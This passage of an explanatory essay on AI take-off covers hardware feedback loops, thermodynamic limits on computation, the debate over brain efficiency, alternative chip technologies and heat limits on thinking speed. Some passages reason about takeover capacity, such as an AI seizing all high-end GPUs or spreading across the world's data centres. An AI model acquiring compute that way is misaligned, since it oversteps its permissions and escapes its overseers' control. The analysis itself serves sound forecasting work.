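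The loop is still incomplete at OpenAI because Jalapeño is designed to run models, not train them. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others to train the next AI engineer, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Google already has its own chips for both.

### The odds of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues divide the hardware side of a take-off into two feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs. Their estimates ignore regulation, war and other human obstacles, and they call them very rough.

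| Loop | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 5 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 1 or more | 80% | 90% |

The return for chip production is 1 almost by definition. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also find better ways to build, the return is above 1 and growth accelerates.

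A return of 5 for chip technology seems to justify more than a 65% chance that the loop accelerates. But the 5 comes from history, when companies increased all research inputs, including laboratories and test wafers. AI researchers would at first increase only the thinking. Suppose that thinking has 40% of the weight in chip research and the physical inputs stay fixed. Under the same kind of simple rule that Tadepalli used for software, each doubling of thought then brings 5 × 0.4 = 2 doublings of computing power per dollar. The loop would still accelerate, but not if thinking had less than 20% of the weight, or if physical inputs were so hard to replace that extra thought soon became useless. The return will also fall as chips get closer to their physical limits.

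The two hardware loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop, but they will take longer to get going and will probably start later. Chip researchers learn much of their craft from one another and write little of it down, so an AI has less to learn from. The work is also more varied than software research, and a computer can't grade the results of laboratory experiments on its own.

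Davidson and colleagues think a gradual acceleration is fairly plausible, and in that scenario it has to come from hardware. Progress would begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually speed up until doublings take months or less.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that self-improving machines are very unlikely to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers even one doubling every two years too slow to count as an explosion.

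One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He also cites Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law. Thorstad argues that this growing difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too.

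He is probably right about that, but it may not be enough to stop the loop. With a return of 5, each doubling takes 2^(1/5) / 2, or 57%, of the time of the one before, instead of half:

24 + 13.8 + 7.9 + … = 56 months

Without diminishing returns the total would be 48 months, so diminishing returns at this rate delay the infinity by only eight months. Progress slows only if the return falls below 1. That may happen, because transistor density now grows much more slowly than it did during most of the period used to estimate the return at 5.

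Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns works better against a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support this model, Bostrom supposed that Moore's law and better software had doubled the ability of computers every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown enormously.

Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times as fast. Energy supply, mining and factory construction are all unlikely to speed up suddenly by thousands of times. This rules out the infinite version, but a tenfold speed-up would still shrink a two-year doubling time to 2.4 months, making premise 3 false. The premise holds only if physical work takes up nearly all of the cycle, and Jalapeño's schedule suggests that it takes up no more than about 60%.

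He also points out that transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet nobody would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This objection counts against Chalmers's combined version but not against the speed explosion alone, which requires researchers to think faster but not to be smarter.

### Slow hands

Yudkowsky considered the possibility that instruments and robot arms, rather than thinking, would hold the researchers back. In that case, he replaced the research curve in the equation with one for progress in sensors and manipulators. The researchers would work on whatever was slowest, and growth would follow the rate at which they could improve it. He later made the same point in economic terms, arguing that an AI will invest where the returns are highest and try to get around any obstacle it meets.

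Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to shorten the delays, for instance by finding quicker ways to build fabs. They cite fruit flies as evidence that physical production can be very fast. A pair of flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, so the total amount of fly brain doubles roughly once a day. However, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and a chip that can may take longer to make.

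But existing robots have to build the better ones. Slow machines must build the first fast assembly line, so investment can't remove the delay in the first round. More laboratories would help only where experiments don't depend on one another's results. Some measurements are also inherently slow. Engineers who want to know whether a transistor will last ten years can age it faster with heat and high voltage, but they still have to wait.

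These delays matter less if software improves first. In the fastest of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then finds ways to build chips and fabs much more quickly. The initial human-level AI would have had to wait more than a year for a chip like Jalapeño to go from tape-out to a data centre. Its successors would begin their hardware work with far better chip designs and plans for faster fabs, although people and existing machines would still have to build the first of those fabs.

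## Whether other kinds of hardware could be much faster

The constraint argument's fourth premise also has to rule out a change of substrate, the physical kind of hardware a mind runs on. Nearly all AI now runs on silicon transistors. If circuits that use superconductors or light could run a mind a thousand times faster, an AI could speed up without better transistors. Physics allows large gains over today's chips, but none of the alternatives is close to replacing them in mass production, and some would save energy without making a mind any faster.

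### The least heat a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must produce heat. We can see why with a box that holds one gas molecule. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started.

One way is to slide a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and V is the volume the molecule has left. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

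work = kT × ln(V / ½V) = kT ln 2

The molecule ends up no hotter than it began, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the amount is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules

The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

This number can't be converted directly to FLOP/s, because the number of bits each operation erases depends on the circuit. The brain also spends energy on many things besides erasing bits. If 7 × 10^21 erasures a second were divided among 10^15 synapses, each synapse would get 7 million a second, but a typical synapse receives about one spike a second or less.

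The physicist David Wolpert also expects estimates of the brain's computation based on Landauer's principle to be far too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's limit this way is like bounding the number of fraudulent votes in an American election by the population of the world. He still found the bound useful against people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

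### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

In late 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses around half a million times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again, which he took as a sign of great waste. He concluded that somebody could build a mind that computes far more efficiently than a brain.

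Jacob Cannell, an engineer who studies AI and neuroscience, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is already near the physical limit of efficiency. This matters for take-off because it affects how much hardware can still improve once machines match the brain. If Cannell is right, those machines will have little room left to improve. If the brain is instead a million times short of the limit, machines could match it and then improve another millionfold, perhaps quickly with AI doing the research.

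Cannell argues that a real computer needs more energy than the Landauer limit for three reasons. One is reliability. A switch holds its bit in place with an energy barrier, but random heat sometimes flips the bit anyway. With a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), about the Landauer limit, the bit is wrong 49% of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 eV it is wrong about 1% of the time. A dependable computer needs roughly 1 eV, or 50 times the limit.

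Wires are another cost. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that a bit spends its energy again at every tile. That comes to between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), close to what real chips use. On the same assumption, a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits a second would use about a watt:

10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

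Cannell thinks that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength in analogue form, with the number of charged particles that cross it representing the result. This count is noisy. If it averages 100,000, it varies by about the square root of that, 316, or one part in 316. That is just precise enough to distinguish the 256 levels of an 8-bit number. At 0.1 eV per particle, 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second would need between 0.1 and 1 watt or so. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, and concludes that it is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a machine of its size.

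*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil, disputes all three energy requirements. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a well-designed machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so it still only has to lose kT ln 2. Computers can also multiply digitally instead of in analogue form. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes a minimum of about 0.32 eV, compared with the roughly 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's analogue version. As for wires, there is no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

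Cannell answered that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Brains and today's chips are both of this kind. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. But he didn't think he needed to rule out better machines in the distant future, because he was arguing against a take-off within days or hours on ordinary hardware.

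With that restriction, his claim is about what engineers can build, and the laws of thermodynamics can't settle it. DaemonicSigil's figures don't settle it either, because a multiplier that loses only 0.32 eV is physically possible but nobody knows how to make one.

#### What wires really need

The physicist Steven Byrnes challenged the claim about wires without appealing to exotic machines. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes compares the lowest voltages at which a transistor and a wire can work reliably:

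transistor: 20 × kT/q = about 500 millivolts

wire: 20 × √(kT × f × Z) = about 0.7 millivolts

Here q is the charge of an electron, f is the range of frequencies the signal occupies, about 3 gigahertz, and Z is the wire's impedance, up to 100 ohms. The factor of 20 keeps both well above thermal noise. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, and chips run their wires at the voltage the transistors need. They therefore use about (500 / 0.7)^2, or 500,000, times as much energy as the wires require.

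Byrnes considers it a coincidence that Cannell's tiles give roughly the right energy for wires on today's chips. The ordinary formula for charging a wire gives a similar figure. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so charging it to half a volt takes about 50 femtojoules per millimetre. The two models differ on how much a lower voltage would help. In Cannell's model, going from 1 volt to a tenth of a volt cuts the energy about tenfold, to 10 femtojoules per millimetre, and lowering the voltage further saves little. In the ordinary formula, the same change cuts the energy a hundredfold, and still lower voltages would save more.

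Another participant, spxtr, tested the tile model on a real cable. Over 100 metres, the cable loses about nine-tenths of a 1-watt signal and can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. This shows that Cannell's figure doesn't hold for all wires, but the cable is far larger than the wires on a chip, so it doesn't show that a nanometre-scale wire could do as well.

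To use the gap, engineers would need a switch that works at about a millivolt, or a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor. Byrnes lists several candidates, including transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling and pairs of piezoelectric blocks, which turn a small voltage into a squeeze and the squeeze into a larger voltage. Some have worked in laboratories. Byrnes thinks a millionfold saving in wire losses is "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect a commercial version soon.

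#### The prize and the larger objection

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Jake Cannell's analysis of brain efficiency but could not judge it, so in April 2023 he announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil each won $150, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Erdil had suggested testing the model on a cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

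The organiser, who described himself as a layman, gave the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments and did not declare who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but the debate made him much more sceptical of them, and he came to think the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

Even if Cannell were right about the physics, his conclusion about take-off would need more support. In the discussion below *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), a commenter objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Unlike a human brain, a data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food. If machines only matched the brain's efficiency, the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would still power the equivalent of 47 million brains at 20 watts each.

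Cannell answered that hardware on this scale takes time to build. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million and estimated that an AI which seized them all could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. He thought a take-off within a week was unlikely, since a human-level AI might take 10^26 FLOP to train and each step beyond it perhaps ten times more. The stock has since grown to around 50 million H100-equivalents, which can do about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP a day at 40% of their rated speed. His bound was reasonable for 2023, but it depended on how many chips existed, not on the efficiency of the brain.

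### How much room silicon has left

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and by about six if they approached the Landauer limit. Reversible machines might go further.

The lower figure comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study from Epoch AI. CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips from silicon transistors. The study splits the energy of one 4-bit operation into two parts:

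energy in transistors = energy per switch × number of switches

energy in wires = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²

It then estimates the best value each quantity might reach.

| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Switches or wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of a wire, per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
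| Average length of a wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The figure of 30 switches comes from a real design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. In a typical circuit, only a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick. The upper figure is much larger because a practical chip also needs circuits to control the multiplier. The lowest energy per switch is about ten times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliable switching.

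With the middle value of each range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues sampled thousands of combinations of values from these ranges and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones, so the equivalent maximum for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

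The estimate of a 207-fold gain over the H100 is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At the recent pace of 29 to 40% a year, a 207-fold gain would take 16 to 21 years from the H100's release in 2022. AI researchers might achieve it sooner, but they could not go much further with conventional silicon.

A rough calculation is consistent with the estimate of six orders of magnitude. An H100 does about 3 × 10^12 eight-bit operations per joule. At the Landauer limit, a joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. If each operation erased only 8 bits, energy efficiency could improve by about seven orders of magnitude. If each erased 500, as today's multiplication circuits do, it could improve by a little over five.

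Ho and colleagues' ceiling of about 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per joule also gives a fairer test of Cannell's claim than the Landauer limit does. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the brain gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and the best possible silicon would be about 24 times as efficient. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is about four times as efficient as the best possible silicon. Cannell could therefore be roughly right about conventional chips, but only if the brain does more computing than Carlsmith's central estimate suggests.

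Better energy efficiency would not make computing much cheaper, because the hardware costs far more than the electricity. Efficiency matters more where the power supply limits how much hardware can run, or where heat stops designers from packing chips closer together.

### Alternatives to conventional chips

The study excludes reversible logic, analogue circuits, optical signals and designs that compute inside the memory. These are good places to look for larger gains.

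| Hardware | Effect on serial speed | Effect on energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Slower | Much lower at low speeds |
| Superconducting | Faster | Much lower, before cooling |
| Optical | Faster for some operations | Lower over long distances |
| Neuromorphic | Faster where memory is the bottleneck | Lower |
| Molecular-mechanical | Unclear | Much lower in theory |

#### Reversible circuits

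An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. Nobody can work out the input from that 0, so the gate has erased information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it.

The circuit also has to move its charge gently. A normal chip connects a wire straight to the power supply and loses much of the energy as heat. If the voltage rises gradually instead, over a time t, the loss is roughly

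heat = C × V² × (RC / t)

where C is the wire's capacitance, R its resistance and V the final voltage. Taking ten times as long cuts the heat per operation to a tenth, and the circuit returns most of the energy to the supply afterwards.

A reversible chip saves energy by running more slowly. If it runs ten times slower, each circuit does a tenth as many operations per second and uses a tenth of the energy on each, so it draws a hundredth of the power. The same power supply can then run a hundred times as many circuits and get ten times the total throughput. An AI company could use this to run more copies of a mind, but each copy would think more slowly, and the company would have to buy a hundred times as much hardware.

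In 2025 the startup Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip, which recovered part of the energy its circuits used. Most of the remaining obstacles are in design. Ho and colleagues note that engineers would have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive at the same time, and Cannell adds that reversible circuits are larger and tolerate less noise. In 2023 Cannell described the field as one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students.

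#### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Two pieces of superconductor with a very thin barrier between them form a Josephson junction, which can switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) using around 10^-19 joules. A simple circuit of these junctions has run at 770 gigahertz, about 400 times the clock speed of an H100. Of the five alternatives, this one seems most likely to both raise serial speed and save energy.

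Most of these circuits work at about 4 kelvins, and cooling takes power. Even a perfect refrigerator needs

(300 − 4) / 4 = 74 joules

of work to remove one joule of heat from 4 kelvins to room temperature, and real ones need several times more. The Landauer limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvins, so near the limit the two effects cancel. The practical advantage comes from the junctions and the lossless wires.

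In 2020 a team at Yokohama National University presented a 4-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions. Parts of it ran at 2.5 gigahertz, and the team estimated that it used about an eightieth of the energy of comparable silicon, including cooling. An H100 has four million times as many transistors as this processor had junctions. Junctions are much larger than transistors, and engineers don't have a dense memory that works well beside them. The lack of such a memory is a serious problem for AI models that read billions of parameters for every token.

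DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain. The physics favours this argument, but Cannell considers superconducting wires on chips impractical for the foreseeable future, which fits the manufacturing record so far.

#### Optical circuits

Light can carry a signal a long way with very little loss. Beams that meet in a suitable pattern of channels can also multiply and add numbers, finishing the whole calculation in about the time light takes to cross the chip. In 2025 the company Lightelligence demonstrated an optical chip that multiplied by a 64-by-64 matrix in a few nanoseconds. A large language model uses matrices thousands of numbers wide, so running the model would require thousands of these 64-by-64 units, or thousands of passes through a single unit.

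Energy use is less impressive so far. Lightmatter's optical processor, also from 2025, ran ordinary neural networks, including a language model. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts:

65.5 × 10^12 / 80 = 8 × 10^11 operations per joule

That is a little over half the H100's peak. Electronic circuits still have to store the numbers and convert them into light and back, and those steps use much of the power.

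The harder problem for optical parts is their size. As *Brain Efficiency* explains, the wavelength of light is about a thousand times longer than the distances at which electrons can represent a bit, so optical parts can't replace the short wires that make up most of a chip. Byrnes agrees, and knows of no plan for replacing even 90% of the wire length on a chip with optical links. Optical links are more useful between chips, where they save energy, but they wouldn't reduce delay much, since a signal in a wire already travels at about half the speed of light.

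#### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip copies some features of the brain, usually by putting memory and arithmetic in the same place. In one design, each crossing in a grid of wires has an adjustable resistance that stores a number. The operator applies a voltage to each row, and the current through each crossing is that voltage multiplied by the stored number. The currents in each column add up, so the grid multiplies the voltages by a matrix without fetching the stored numbers from a separate memory.

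Cannell estimates that reading 10^15 bits from memory 3 centimetres away takes 3,000 joules. A network the size of a brain that did this 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. A machine that kept the connection strengths in place and moved only the neurons' outputs would send about a ten-thousandth as much data, so it would use only 30 watts.

The same change would help with speed. Cannell points out that a 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A developer would need about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network, and together they could run 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed. Adding GPUs would give more copies instead of faster ones. Putting the memory next to the arithmetic would remove that limit. Cerebras's wafer partly does this already, using ordinary digital circuits and keeping a model in on-chip memory.

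In 2025 researchers ran a small language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2, Intel's experimental neuromorphic chip. In preliminary results, it produced up to three times as many tokens as a similar model on a small GPU, for about half the energy. That is a useful gain but far short of the ten-thousandfold reduction in Cannell's example. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger than the model tested.

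Analogue versions also have trouble with precision. Cannell reasons that each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many charged particles, so the savings shrink quickly. The analogue designs he reviewed came close to his estimate for the brain only below 4 bits. He does not expect neuromorphic chips to become very viable until Moore's law has mostly ended, and doubts that they will replace GPUs completely even then.

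#### Molecular machines

A computer can represent numbers with moving parts instead of electricity. A rod that slides between two positions stores a bit, and designers have proposed building rods and joints out of single molecules. Parts that slide smoothly could pass most of their energy on to the next step, so the machine could be reversible and use very little power.

A push travels through a solid at the speed of sound, which even in diamond is more than 10,000 times slower than light. The delay is very short over a few nanometres, but a large molecular computer would need electrical or optical links between its parts. Byrnes describes a less radical version, in which a tiny cantilever opens and closes an electrical contact. The cantilever could carry the charge of a thousand electrons and so respond to a thousandth of the usual voltage, though it might stick or wear out.

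Nobody has built a working molecular-mechanical processor, or a factory that could place its atoms. Yudkowsky has long expected a superintelligence to develop this kind of nanotechnology. Cannell thinks the most practical nanomachines would resemble living cells, which already copy DNA using close to the minimum possible energy. A computer made from them would be something like a million brains in vats, and would need years to learn. His argument is weakest where a machine can use materials that cells can't, such as metals and hard crystals. But such a machine seems unlikely to arrive early in a take-off, since existing equipment would have to build the first one.

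The same difficulty applies in a milder form to every alternative here. A new kind of hardware needs its own production lines, and a chip factory takes years to build. Superconducting and neuromorphic chips could eventually make the fourth premise false, but probably not in the months after an AI first reaches human level.

### Distance and heat

A mind on any of these kinds of hardware has to send signals from one side to the other. Light covers only 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock. The brain's fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal covers a similar distance, 10 centimetres, in a millisecond, which is about the shortest time between two spikes.

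| Machine | Width | Signal speed | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10 centimetres | 100 metres per second | 1 millisecond |
| Brain-sized computer | 10 centimetres | Half the speed of light | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| Data centre | 300 metres | Two-thirds, in glass fibre | 1.5 microseconds |
| Data centres on two continents | 10,000 kilometres | Two-thirds, in glass fibre | 50 milliseconds |

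By this measure, a brain-sized computer could think more than a million times as fast as a person, and a mind that filled a data centre could still think nearly 700 times as fast.

Heat, however, makes high speeds harder to reach. If each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster gives off a thousand times the heat. Cannell calculates that a machine as efficient as the brain, running a thousand times faster, would give off about 10 kilowatts. Spread over the brain's surface of about 0.01 square metres, that is a million watts per square metre, roughly what a GPU's cooling system already handles. At a million times human speed, it would be a billion watts per square metre, about 16 times what the Sun's surface gives off.

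Cannell uses these figures to explain why the brain is slow. On a small energy budget, a large memory that runs slowly is more useful than a small one that runs fast. But the figures also imply that a machine no more efficient than a brain could think roughly a thousand times faster with today's cooling.

To go faster still, engineers can spread the machine out, which makes it easier to cool but lengthens the signal paths. The two limits together give a rough maximum. Let P be the power the mind uses at human speed, s the speed-up, q the heat that each square metre can shed and v the speed of signals. The machine uses sP watts, so it covers sP/q square metres and is √(sP/q) metres wide. If it is to keep the brain's proportions, a signal has to cross it in a millisecond divided by s:

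√(sP/q) / v = 0.001 / s

s^(3/2) = 0.001 × v × √(q/P)

The table assumes signals at half the speed of light and a million watts per square metre.

| Mind | Power at human speed | Maximum speed-up | Total power | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 20 watts | 100,000 | 2 megawatts | 1.4 metres |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on today's chips | 1 kilowatt | 28,000 | 28 megawatts | 5 metres |
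| 10^17 FLOP/s on today's chips | 110 kilowatts | 5,900 | 650 megawatts | 25 metres |
| 1,000 brain-equivalents on today's chips | 1 megawatt | 2,800 | 2.8 gigawatts | 53 metres |

These maximum speeds account only for heat and distance, and memory and software keep today's AI systems far below them. Real data centres also need space for pipes and power supplies, but shedding a tenth as much heat per square metre only halves the maximum. A mind could exceed these figures if its distant parts rarely had to communicate, but would fall short of them if each thought required signals to cross it many times.

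The mind in the last row, with a thousand times the computing capacity of a brain, could still run thousands of times faster than a person, but at that speed it would need about three times the power of Colossus 2. An AI could find more power by spreading across the world's data centres, but a signal between continents takes 50 times as long as one crossing a brain. The AI would then have many fast minds, but any thought that needed all of them at once would be slower than a human thought.
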